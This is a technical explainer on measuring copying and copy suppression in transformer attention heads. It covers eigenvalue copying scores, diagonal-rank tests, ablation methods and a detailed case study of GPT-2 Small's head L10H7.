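The simplest choice for E is the embedding matrix W_E, which is right for models without MLPs and for heads in the first layer, which read the residual stream before any MLP has run. For later heads in GPT-2 Small, an experiment by McDougall and colleagues supports using the effective embedding. They ran the model on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 3,000 web documents and measured its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. The loss was 3.047 normally and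 3.044 when they subtracted W_E from the residual stream immediately after the first MLP added its output.

Removing the raw embedding therefore did no harm on average. A score based on W_E describes an input that the later layers of GPT-2 Small can do without, although an individual head might still use it. This may be because GPT-2 Small uses the same weights to embed and unembed tokens, which makes W_U W_E symmetric. With the raw embedding alone, "Obama" would get the same logit after "Barack" as "Barack" gets after "Obama". The first MLP can break this symmetry by giving each token a new vector. Models that learn the two matrices separately may not need this correction, so it is worth repeating the experiment before using the effective embedding in another model.

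The effective embedding is a table with one column per token. Each column is the first MLP's output for that token's embedding, computed with the first layer's attention switched off. Although the MLP is nonlinear, the table is still a matrix, so M becomes W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E) and the 64-by-64 shortcut works as before.

The effective embedding only approximates the input a later head receives. McDougall and colleagues tested it on the keys of L10H7, using text where that head helped the model most. When they kept only the part of the key input that lay along the effective embedding, attention to the relevant tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was 0.06 when they instead used the residual stream just before the head, taken from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and the start-of-text token. These results concern keys, and the copying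 score depends on values, but a table of such residual stream vectors could also serve as E. Building it would require running every vocabulary token through all the earlier layers.

### W_OV alone or the full circuit

Some analyses leave out the vocabulary and compute the score from W_OV, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_O. This measures whether a head writes along the same directions in the residual stream that it reads from. By the same swapping rule, the nonzero eigenvalues of the full circuit are those of

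W_OV (W_E W_U)

The two scores therefore differ only because of the 768-by-768 matrix W_E W_U. If this matrix were a positive multiple of the identity, they would be equal. In practice, embeddings are much larger along some directions than others, which can make the scores very different. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and W_OV has the rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 1 and 2 and a score of 1. If W_E W_U stretches the first dimension by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, the product has the rows (−10, −3) and (20, 4). Its eigenvalues are −3 ± i√11, so the score is −6 / (2√20), or about −0.67.

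Real heads seem to be less extreme. TransformerLens computes both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and describes them as "highly (but not perfectly!) correlated", with a few outliers that it doesn't explain. W_OV is therefore adequate for a first look, but supporting a claim about tokens requires the full circuit.

Copying can be hard to see in W_OV, as in a small three-layer model that Bhargav and Gu trained to continue sequences of vectors. Each vector in a sequence is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The OV matrices in the first layer did not look like copying matrices. But when Bhargav and Gu applied them to vectors from the residual stream, the output was close to a multiple of the input, with an R² of 0.83, compared with about 0.60 for random vectors. On average, the part of the output outside the space spanned by the embedding had 84% of the output's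 length. The heads copied the sequence but also wrote a lot outside that space, and looking at the whole OV matrix mixes the two.

W_OV has an advantage for heads that copy something other than tokens. A head that passes a grammatical feature to later layers may have little direct effect on the logits, so W_OV describes its behavior more closely.

### Weighted sum or count of positive eigenvalues

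The copying score counts large eigenvalues more heavily than small ones. The alternative, the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive or have a positive real part, counts them all equally. The two can disagree about which way a head leans:

| Nonzero eigenvalues | Weighted score (−1 to 1) | Fraction positive (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and five times −1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| −10 and five times 1 | −0.33 | 0.83 |
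| 0.1 + i and 0.1 − i | 0.10 | 1 |

In the first row, the head raises tokens' own logits on average, almost entirely through one set of tokens. That set has the same weight in the count as each of the five weaker sets. In the last row, the matrix is nearly a quarter-turn rotation, so the head hardly copies. The count is still perfect because both eigenvalues have a positive real part.

The fraction also depends on how one treats zero eigenvalues. Over all 50,257 eigenvalues of M, it can't exceed 64/50,257, or about 0.1%, because at most 64 are nonzero. Removing the zeros isn't trivial, because a computer rarely returns them exactly. TransformerLens includes a demonstration with a 5-by-5 matrix of rank 2, whose nonzero eigenvalues are −6.29 and 2.31. The standard routine also returned three values smaller than a millionth in magnitude, one positive and two negative. Counting all five gives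 a fraction of 2/5 instead of the correct 1/2, while the weighted score is −0.46 either way. Computing the eigenvalues from the small 64-by-64 matrix avoids this problem.

The weighted score is the better default because its numerator is the total effect of tokens on their own logits, but one very large eigenvalue can determine the result. A scatter plot of the eigenvalues clearly shows when this happens, and the fraction is also worth reporting.

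### Centering the unembedding

A very large eigenvalue can come from a part of M that has no effect on the model's predictions. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and a head's M is minus the identity, with rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each token lowers its own logit by 1, and the score is −1, which suggests pure suppression. If the head also adds 3 to every logit, whichever token it attends to, M has rows (2, 3) and (3, 2), with eigenvalues 5 and −1. The score is then (5 − 1) / (5 + 1), or 0.67, which suggests mostly copying. But softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the two heads have exactly the same effect on the probabilities.

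Subtracting the mean of each column from M fixes this. Both matrices then have rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), with eigenvalues −1 and 0, so both score −1. Subtracting the average row from W_U has the same effect and doesn't require forming M. This centering averages over the 50,257 tokens, whereas the centering in layer normalisation averages over the 768 numbers in one vector.

The problem gets worse with a larger vocabulary. If M maps the all-ones vector to a multiple of itself, or if its columns all have the same sum, adding a constant c to every entry changes one eigenvalue by c times the number of tokens. In the example, the change is 3 × 2 = 6, which moves the eigenvalue from −1 to 5. With 50,257 tokens, adding 0.02 to every logit changes an eigenvalue by about 1,005, which is more than the average nonzero eigenvalue of a head that raises each token's own logit by 1.

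Centering also changes the score in less contrived cases. The "cat", "dog" and "pet" head scores 1/3 without centering and about 0.20 with it, because attending to "cat" raises the logits of most tokens in the small vocabulary.

After centering, the score is also unaffected by any output the head writes regardless of the attended token. Such output adds the same column u to every column of M. Because the entries of u and of each column of the centered M sum to zero, this addition leaves all the eigenvalues unchanged. This is convenient with the effective embedding, because any component shared by all the token vectors doesn't affect the score.

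Using a plain average over the vocabulary is a convention. It gives a rare token like " RandomRedditor" the same weight as " the". An average weighted by frequency would also leave the probabilities unchanged but could produce a different score, so it is best to use the same kind of average for all the heads in a comparison. Anyone unsure whether their software has already done the centering can safely do it again.

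### Existing code and the row convention

TransformerLens can compute the score for every head of GPT-2 Small in a few seconds:

```
full = model.embed.W_E @ model.OV @ model.unembed.W_U
eig = full.eigenvalues
score = eig.sum(-1).real / eig.abs().sum(-1)
```

The library stores each head's matrix as two thin factors, computes the eigenvalues from their small product, and omits the extra zero eigenvalues. This code uses the raw embedding and does not divide each token's vector by its standard deviation. Replacing `model.embed.W_E` with another table of the same shape changes either choice.

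TransformerLens treats vectors as rows and multiplies by weights on the right, so the order of the matrices looks reversed. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* lists W_E as 50,257 × 768, each head's W_V as 768 × 64, its W_O as 64 × 768 and W_U as 768 × 50,257. The full circuit is W_E W_V W_O W_U, the transpose of M, and the small matrix is W_O W_U W_E W_V. Subtracting the average of the columns of W_U from each column centers the unembedding. Mixing up the rows and columns of the full circuit doesn't affect the score, but it would invalidate any analysis that ranks a token's own logit against the others.

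The notebook shows its GPT-2 Small results for all 144 heads as colored grids, with no table of numbers. It singles out only L11H11, which has a high score for W_OV and eigenvalues that look roughly as expected for copying. Getting exact scores for the other heads requires running the code.

### Setting a threshold

Elhage and colleagues did not state a cutoff for counting a head as copying. As a rough guide from random matrix theory, a random 64-by-64 matrix typically scores about 0.02 above or below zero. But a real head's baseline depends on the model's embeddings. In the extreme case where W_E W_U had rank 1, S would have only one nonzero eigenvalue, and every random head would score exactly 1 or −1.

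A better baseline keeps the model's own W_E and W_U and draws the entries of W_V and W_O from a normal distribution. The matrix G stays the same, so each draw needs only about 41 million multiplications, and thousands of draws are practical. The threshold can then be the absolute score that only one random head in 1,000 exceeds. On average, about 0.14 of 144 random heads would exceed it.

Trained weights differ from random ones in other ways, so a useful second control combines the W_V of one head with the W_O of another. This keeps the statistics of trained weights but breaks the link between what a head reads and what it writes. However, two heads that copy names may use the same directions and score highly even when mixed. A head that scores well above both baselines has a structure that chance is unlikely to produce. Finding out how high a score must be before the head reliably copies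 in real text requires running the model.

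## How to confirm that a high-scoring head copies

A high eigenvalue copying score means that when a head attends to a token, it raises that token's own logit, on average over the vocabulary. The score doesn't show which tokens the head copies, or whether the head ever attends to them in real text. The checks below are in order of increasing effort. The diagonal test needs little more than the weights, the later checks require running the model on text, and the last requires intervening on the model as it runs.

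### The diagonal and its ranks

For each token i, the diagonal test uses the diagonal entry M_ii and its rank among all the entries in its column. The diagonal entries take very little computation, but the ranks require computing whole columns, which takes about 160 billion multiplications per head in GPT-2 Small. A graphics card can do this in seconds, a few thousand columns at a time, so the full matrix never has to fit in memory.

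A convenient summary is the share of tokens whose own logit ranks in the top k, for example the top 5. With k = 1, the share is only one half for the "cat" and "dog" matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4), because attending to either token raises "dog" the most. The same matrix has a perfect eigenvalue score. Ranks don't change when a head adds the same amount to every logit, so they need no centering. But they don't measure the size of the effect. A head that raises each token's own logit by a thousandth and leaves the others alone gets perfect ranks, yet it has no noticeable effect on the output.

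Much of GPT-2's vocabulary consists of rare tokens and word fragments, so a head that copies only names could do badly when tested on the whole vocabulary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore tested only names. They studied three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which they called name movers. These are the heads that GPT-2 Small mainly uses to complete sentences about two people, such as Mary and John.

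To check that the name movers copy names in general, they recorded the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP. They multiplied this vector by the head's W_OV and the unembedding, and applied the final layer normalisation. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on the name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

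Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lowered the logit of the right name. For these, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV and computed the same score. It was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Five tokens drawn at random would include the right name only about once in 10,000 tries, so 12% is a surprisingly high baseline. The average may combine a minority of high-scoring heads with many that score near zero. It is fairer to compare a head's copy score with those of other heads in its model than with chance.

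The copy score is a diagonal test restricted to 100 English first names, and it uses vectors from real prompts instead of a table of embeddings. Like other rank-based tests, it can't distinguish a strong output from a weak one, because the final layer normalisation scales both to the same size. It also doesn't use the head's attention.

### What the diagonal missed in a character-level model

An analysis that ignores attention can go wrong, as the six-layer model trained on Nietzsche's writings shows. Its highest-scoring head, L5H0, had a copying score of 0.615. The model's creator first looked at the eigenvectors to find out what L5H0 copied, but they were hard to use because each one mixes all the characters, and characters with long embedding or unembedding vectors dominate the mixture.

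The diagonal was easier to interpret because each entry belongs to a single character, so one can divide it by the lengths of that character's embedding and unembedding vectors. Many characters still had large positive entries after this correction, and the quotation mark had the largest, at 0.594. This suggested that the head might have learned that quotation marks come in pairs. If so, it should attend to unmatched quotation marks.

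On a handful of test sentences, the head mostly attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which is the attention pattern of an induction head. For example, at the second "c" in a prompt that repeated "cat", it attended to "a", and when "dog" replaced "cat", it attended to "o". In one prompt with a repetition, however, it attended mainly to something else. In two prompts where it had nothing to match, it attended to the first position.

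Attending to an opening bracket raised the logit of the closing bracket by 0.556, and attending to a closing bracket lowered the logits of both kinds. These weights suggested another grammatical role for L5H0, because a head that attended to unclosed brackets could use them to complete the pairs. But in the string "A (B (C) D", where the first bracket is still open, L5H0 attended more to the second, which is already closed. It was following the latest bracket, whether or not that bracket was already closed.

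The evidence against both guesses is only suggestive, because it comes from a few hand-written prompts. Still, it was enough to change the description of the head from one that has learned punctuation rules to one that copies by induction. To apply a grammar rule, the head would also have to attend to the right character at the right time.

### Behavior on random tokens

Random tokens offer a cleaner test of attention and output together. Olsson and colleagues used them to build a copying evaluator, which scores each head as follows:

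1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and run the model on them.
2. Multiply the head's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on every logit.
3. Subtract the mean logit and set negative values to zero, so that only raised logits count.
4. Divide the amount for the attended token by the total for all the tokens in the sample.
5. Rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 samples.

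If a head attends to "mat" and step 3 leaves 3 for "mat" and a total of 1 for the other 24 tokens, the ratio is 3/4. By this description, a head that raises only the attended token should get a ratio of 1. Olsson and colleagues give the maximum as 0.5, which would be the maximum if the denominator counted the attended token twice. Anyone rebuilding the evaluator should therefore check the range of their version.

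The scale looks like that of the eigenvalue copying score, but a score of 0 means something different. If a head's output is unrelated to the attended token, that token gets about 1/25 of the total on average, which becomes roughly −0.9 after rescaling. The head's eigenvalue score is about 0. The evaluator gives a suppression head −1, so it barely separates heads that suppress tokens from heads that ignore them. Reversing the sign of the head's output before step 3 would reveal suppression, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

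Olsson and colleagues plotted their evaluator against the eigenvalue copying score for the heads of small attention-only models. They report that the two measures correlate well but don't state a coefficient. The measures are also not fully independent. In a one-layer model with no MLP, a head's effect on the logits is a weighted sum of columns of M, so the evaluator in effect samples those columns and compares the diagonal entries with a few others. A good match in such a model shows that the eigenvalues summarise the diagonal well, but it is weaker evidence that M describes what heads do in deeper models.

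Olsson and colleagues at first used the term "induction head" loosely, for several properties that tended to occur together, but later defined it by behavior. They relied on behavior for larger models because analysing weights and eigenvalues becomes "much more complicated" in large models with MLPs. Without MLPs, and with the attention weights held fixed, every path from a token to the logits is a product of matrices, so researchers can list the paths and study each one. No fixed matrix describes an MLP, because its response to one part of the residual stream depends on the rest. The behavioral test avoids this problem by using the vectors the head actually receives.

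It also made the definition easy to apply elsewhere. Tom Lieberum used it to find likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly in the middle and later layers. But the scores form a continuum, and Olsson and colleagues found a less sharp divide in their full-size models than in their small ones, so a cutoff is harder to justify in a large model.

The copying evaluator uses 25 tokens without repetition, but testing for induction requires a repeated sequence and a separate score for prefix matching. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five heads that attended most to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that raised that token's logit most. In the sentences about Mary and John, however, the output of these two heads helps later heads locate the first appearance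 of the repeated name, so that the name movers attend less to it. A head that copies random tokens may therefore serve another purpose in ordinary text.

### Direct logit attribution on real text

Direct logit attribution measures what a head contributes to a token's logit in an actual sentence. It takes the head's output at the last position, applies the scaling of the final layer normalisation, and computes the dot product with the token's row of the unembedding. One run of the model gives the result for every head and position. If a head copies, it should contribute more to a token's logit the more it attends to that token.

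Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 of their sentences. The name movers gave the right name an average of 59% of their attention. The more attention they gave either name, the more they wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues left out the final scaling after finding that approximate corrections for it gave similar results. Together with the copy score, these results support the claim that the heads attend to the names and raise the logits of the names they attend to.

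The method ignores what later layers do with a head's output, so it misses copying that only a later head uses. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives an example in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer attention-only models, the head that attends to the previous token copies that token into a separate part of the residual stream, where the induction head's QK circuit reads it. The first head's direct effect on the logits could be close to zero even though it copies faithfully.

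### Removing the head

Ablation replaces a head's output and measures how much the model's predictions change. It is the most direct evidence that the model uses a head, but the result depends heavily on the replacement. Setting the output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike those in training, so many researchers instead substitute the head's average output over a set of texts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which removes information about which name appears while preserving the information that a name belongs in that position.

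Whether a head's output is set to zero or replaced with its average can change the conclusion. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied three small models that answer arithmetic problems largely by copying the last number in their written reasoning. In Gemma-2-2B, setting the output of head L14H4 to zero lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, while replacing it with the head's average output lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

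Liu also shows the value of a control. Liu ranked heads by how much they attended to the right answer, then ablated the top ones on separate problems. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the top five reduced accuracy from 99% to 79%, while zeroing five random heads did not change it on average. With the top five zeroed, none of the 21 wrong answers was an exact copy of a number in the text, and 14 were two or three times the right answer. This suggests that the five heads did the copying, and that without them the model calculated an answer instead.

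A small effect is harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing the top five heads did no harm, and accuracy collapsed only after Liu had removed about 14 to 17 of them. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 Small at once, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%. Other heads compensated, including eight that they named backup name movers. L10H7, which normally lowers the right name's logit, began to raise it. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused this compensation, but they did not test this.

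To measure a head's own effect without such compensation, one can hold the other heads fixed. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with different names, and kept every other head's output as it was in the original run. The change could then reach the logits only directly or through MLPs. Replacing the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the gap between the two names' logits, and replacing the output of L10H7 or L11H10 widened it.

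Olsson and colleagues held only the attention patterns fixed. They ran the model once to record every pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every head using its recorded pattern. The ablation then affects what later heads copy but not where they attend, which suits a claim about copying. They did this only in their smaller models because it took by far the most compute of all their measurements.

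Scherlis replaced a head's behavior with the rule it was thought to follow. If the head followed the rule exactly, the model should do as well as before. Making an induction head attend only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65% of the loss that ablating the head would cause. Adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter measures what the rule leaves out, which ablation alone would not show.

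A head can also copy well but have little effect on the model's accuracy. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reports copying scores for all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta. Many heads scored highly, most of them in the last third of the network, but only a few also matched prefixes. When Bansal and colleagues removed heads from least to most important on 14 language tasks, the model's total copying score fell quickly from the start, so unimportant heads accounted for a good part of the copying. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

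### Copying scores in recent studies

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 use eigenvalues to find copying heads. Most run the model on repeated text, and several measure only attention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeated sequences of 50 random tokens in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their induction score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same kind of score, along with an "anti-induction" score for attention to the earlier occurrence itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also labels heads by thresholds on their attention. It checks the weights too, but only for K-composition with earlier heads, not the OV circuit.

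These attention scores do not depend on what the head writes. A head that attends to a token and lowers its logit gets the same score as one that attends to it and raises its logit. Even the "anti-induction" score measures only where a head attends, so a high value does not show that the head suppresses tokens.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, measured copying by intervention. They ran a model on a sequence of random tokens that begins to repeat, then on a version with the first half replaced so that nothing repeats. They moved one head's output at the last position from the first run into the second. The token copying score is the resulting increase in the probability of the token that would have continued the repetition. In Llama-2-7B, this score correlated at 0.63 with a score based on attention. Attention is thus a reasonable way to shortlist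 heads, but it explains only about 40% of the variation in their token copying scores.

When Feucht and colleagues ablated the 32 heads with the highest token copying scores, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated word for word. Other heads copied whole words by meaning. When a word such as "windowpane" was split into several tokens, these heads attended to its last token and raised the probability of tokens in the rest of the word. This copying appears mostly in the off-diagonal entries of M, so a head that does it can have a low eigenvalue score.

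Unlike most recent studies, Adhikari reports the eigenvalue ratio itself, for the tiny models trained on names. The study calls the ratio the "fraction of positive eigenvalues", although the formula is the weighted score. The study of the Nietzsche model, which is also small, reports the ratio too.

The main scores differ in what they measure, what counts as no copying, and whether they can reveal suppression:

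| Score | What it measures | Range | Value for a head that neither copies nor suppresses | Reveals suppression? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue copying score (Adhikari) | average effect of tokens on their own logits, relative to the size of the eigenvalues | −1 to 1 | about 0 | yes, if negative |
| Copying evaluator (Olsson and colleagues) | attended token's share of the raised logits among 25 random tokens | −1 to 1 | about −0.9 | only with the sign reversed |
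| Copying score (Bansal and colleagues) | a similar share, for 100 to 892 random tokens | 0 to 1 | near 0 | only with the sign reversed |
| Copy score (Wang and colleagues) | how often a name ranks in its own top five | 0 to 100% | low; average head below 20% | only with the sign reversed |
| Token copying score (Feucht and colleagues) | change in the right token's probability after moving one head's output | −1 to 1 | about 0 | barely, as the probability starts near zero |
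| Induction score (Yin and Steinhardt) | attention to the token after the earlier occurrence | 0 to 1 | depends only on attention | no |

A score of 0.6 therefore means something different in each row, and a cutoff from one study does not carry over to another. Even the two scores built on the same idea differ, because Bansal and colleagues skip the rescaling, use longer sequences and apply a softmax to the logits first. Two scores can still be compared by how they rank the heads of one model. If a head ranks near the top by eigenvalues but not on random tokens, the next step is to check whether it attends to the tokens it could copy, and whether the vectors it reads there still resemble the embeddings used to compute M.

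## Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small: head L10H7

L10H7 is the best understood suppression head, and it was puzzling at first. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences about Mary and John to complete, and found two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that attended to the right name and lowered its logit, which they called negative name mover heads. On average, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one, and it would have done better without these two heads. In the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues isolated for the task, with L11H10 already removed, also removing L10H7 widened the gap from 3.13 to 4.07.

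Training reduces a model's average loss, so heads that work against the right answer are surprising. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge", because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. McDougall and colleagues found a more specific explanation by looking at what L10H7 does in ordinary web text. The head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict, if that token appears in the context. Such a prediction is often a mistaken repetition in ordinary text, although it is correct in the sentences about Mary and John.

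### Three steps

McDougall and colleagues divide copy suppression into three steps. With the prompt "All's fair in love and", they are:

1. Prior copying: earlier layers predict that "love" comes next, because it appeared earlier in the sentence.
2. Attention: at "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. Suppression: L10H7 lowers the logit of "love".

Suppose that before the third step the model gives "love" a probability of 50% and "war" 20%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probabilities become about 27% and 29%. "War" is now the top prediction, although the head did not change its logit.

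The same thing happens in a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords. Just before "passwords", the earlier layers predict a second "Adobe", and L10H7 suppresses it.

To see how typical these examples are, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average across OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted all three steps as present if a token from the context was among the model's top ten predictions just before L10H7, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. They read the early predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model. In 80% of the sample, a token met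 all three criteria.

This sample favors cases where the head is useful. Over all predictions, L10H7 does harm almost as often as it helps, and most heads in the last three layers do harm on more than a quarter of predictions. L10H7 is still useful on average, since removing its direct effect on the logits raised the model's loss by 0.0102, and removing its effects through later layers raised it by 0.0016. The full OV circuit describes the direct effect, so we should be able to learn most of what the head does from its weights.

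### What the head writes

McDougall and colleagues computed L10H7's full OV circuit using the effective embedding. The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of the 50,257 entries in its column for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. If the diagonal entries were unrelated to the rest of their columns, these figures would be about 0.02% and 5%.

The result also holds in real text, where the vectors the head reads contain much more than a single token. McDougall and colleagues collected pairs of positions in which L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier token. In 78.24% of the pairs, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. The version of the paper published at the 2024 BlackboxNLP workshop repeats all three percentages.

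The tokens that L10H7 doesn't suppress are mostly function words, such as " of", " that", " their", " the" and " to". An appendix reports that 92.59% of tokens are suppressed, leaving 3,724 exceptions, but doesn't state the cutoff. A random sample of these exceptions includes "plainly", "utterly" and "holding", but few nouns. One reason function words aren't suppressed may be that they have shorter unembedding vectors than most tokens. A shorter vector tends to give a smaller change in the token's logit and a less extreme rank.

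L10H7 also suppresses related forms of the word it attends to. In 42% of the pairs from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as a plural, a different spelling or a word with the same root. When the head attended to " prisons", it suppressed " prison" most, and when it attended to "keley", the second half of "Berkeley", it suppressed " Berkeley" most. Related tokens have similar vectors, but McDougall and colleagues consider the average cosine similarity in these cases, 0.52, too low to fully explain the effect. They suggest calling the behavior semantic copy suppression.

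A head can suppress an attended token's relatives along with the token itself without weakening its eigenvalue score. If attending to either "Hello" or " Hello" lowers both logits by 1, the matrix on these two tokens has eigenvalues −2 and 0, so the score is −1. The score weakens when a head suppresses or copies only the relative instead of the attended token.

### From diagonal ranks to eigenvalues

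The percentages above are ranks of diagonal entries, not eigenvalues. Neither version of the paper reports an eigenvalue copying score for L10H7, and the TransformerLens notebook gives no exact figure. But we can infer the sign of the score from the ranks.

We first need the signs of the diagonal entries. Center M so that each column sums to zero, which leaves the ranks unchanged. If a diagonal entry is among the ten lowest in its column and is still positive, then more than 50,000 entries are positive, and at most nine negative entries must balance them. This is possible but very implausible. If a positive diagonal entry is only in the lowest 5%, the entries below it must average −19 times its value or lower. We can therefore safely assume that nearly all of the 98.86% are negative.

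The eigenvalues of L10H7's centered M add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. These entries are negative for 98.86% of tokens, which leaves about 570 tokens. To cancel the negative entries, the entries for those 570 tokens would have to be positive and, on average, about 87 times as large in magnitude. The sum of the eigenvalues is therefore almost certainly negative, and so is the head's eigenvalue copying score.

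The ranks don't determine how negative it is. Consider a head whose M on three tokens has the rows

(−1, 0.9, −0.9), (−0.9, −1, 0.9) and (0.9, −0.9, −1)

Each diagonal entry is the lowest in its column, so this head passes the diagonal test for suppression perfectly. After centering, its eigenvalues are 0 and about −1 ± 1.56i, which give a score of −0.54. A head that only lowers each token's own logit by 1 has the same top ranks but a score of −1, so the ranks don't determine the score. They also don't show whether most of L10H7's 64 nonzero eigenvalues are negative, because a few large negative ones could outweigh many small positive ones.

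*ReDeEP* proposes supplementing the trace with Gershgorin's circle theorem, but this is unlikely to help here. According to the theorem, every eigenvalue lies in a disc in the complex plane centered on one of the diagonal entries, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. In GPT-2 Small, each row has 50,256 other entries, so a disc around a negative entry will normally extend far into the positive numbers. Computing the eigenvalues from the 64-by-64 matrix is easier.

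### Where the head attends

A head that lowered the logit of every token in the context would do a lot of damage. L10H7 is useful because it attends mainly to tokens that the model is about to predict. To test this on the weights, McDougall and colleagues built a second vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix, this time from the QK circuit. Its entry for a predicted token p and a context token c is

u_p^T W_QK e_c

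where u_p is the unembedding vector of p and e_c is the effective embedding of c. The unembedding vector is used as the query because a residual stream that strongly predicts "love" should contain a large component in the direction of u for "love". In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry was the largest. So if the model predicts "love" and nothing else is in the residual stream, the head prefers "love" to almost any other token in the context.

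There is another possible explanation. GPT-2 Small uses the same weights to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector that predicts "love" resembles the one that represents "love" as the current token. A head that simply looks for earlier occurrences of the current token could also have a large diagonal. L3H0 is such a head, which Wang and colleagues call a duplicate token head. As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the unembedding in the query with embeddings. The 2024 version gives the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row, where 1 is the best possible. With the effective embedding as the key, the results were:

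| Query | L10H7 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding (a predicted token) | 1 | 1,937 |
| Raw or effective embedding (the current token) | 65 to 79 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns, which is good evidence that L10H7 responds to predictions. A rank of 79 out of 50,257 is still very high, so the head probably also has some preference for repeats of the current token. GPT-2 Small stores the raw embedding and the unembedding as one matrix, but they give different results here, presumably because the software folds the weights of the final layer normalisation into the unembedding.

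When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the query along the attended token's unembedding vector, L10H7's attention to that token often fell considerably, so the rest of the query matters too. In the sentences about Mary and John, they split the head's extra attention to the right name into contributions from earlier components. The largest came from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, as expected under copy suppression. But for both heads, the part of the output perpendicular to the name's unembedding vector contributed slightly more than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the perpendicular part represents.

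### Keeping only copy suppression

Copy suppression could be real and still be a small part of what L10H7 does. To measure its share, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It has two parts:

- The OV part splits the head's output into one vector for each attended token. It keeps only the component of each vector along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if the component is negative.
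- The QK part keeps the contributions of the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, according to the logit lens. It replaces all other contributions with their averages.

In "All's fair in love and", the head could therefore still lower the logit of "love" after attending to it, but it could not use "fair" to raise the logit of another word.

They compared the model's predictions before and after the ablation using the KL divergence. For an original distribution π and a changed distribution π′, this is the sum over tokens of π log(π/π′), and it is zero if the distributions are identical. The share of the head's effect that the ablation preserves is

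1 − (average divergence after this ablation) / (average divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average)

The full ablation preserved 76.9% of L10H7's effect. The OV ablation alone preserved 81.1% and the QK ablation alone 95.2%, so most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes. In the 1% of predictions where L10H7 mattered most, the full ablation preserved 88.1%.

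This is a strong result, given that the OV part reduces each 768-dimensional vector to a single direction. However, the figure depends on the measure. The ablation preserved 82% of the head's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of its effect as measured by the average absolute change in loss, which doesn't let helpful and harmful changes cancel. The KL divergence gives little weight to tokens with low predicted probability, so if the head changes the logit of an unlikely token that turns out to be correct, the loss changes but the KL divergence hardly does.

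L10H7's 76.9% should also be compared with the results for other heads, not with zero. McDougall and colleagues applied the ablation to every head in the last three layers. L10H7 had the highest share, but many other heads exceeded 50% with the OV and QK restrictions applied. Some of the 76.9% may therefore reflect what late heads have in common, or how lenient the ablation is.

The QK part is especially lenient. It uses predictions to choose which tokens to keep but leaves the head's original attention to those tokens in place. This shows that L10H7's important attention goes to predicted tokens, but not that the predictions cause the attention. In a stricter experiment, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention score for each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. This preserved only 25% of the effect, even though they left the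 head's output unrestricted.

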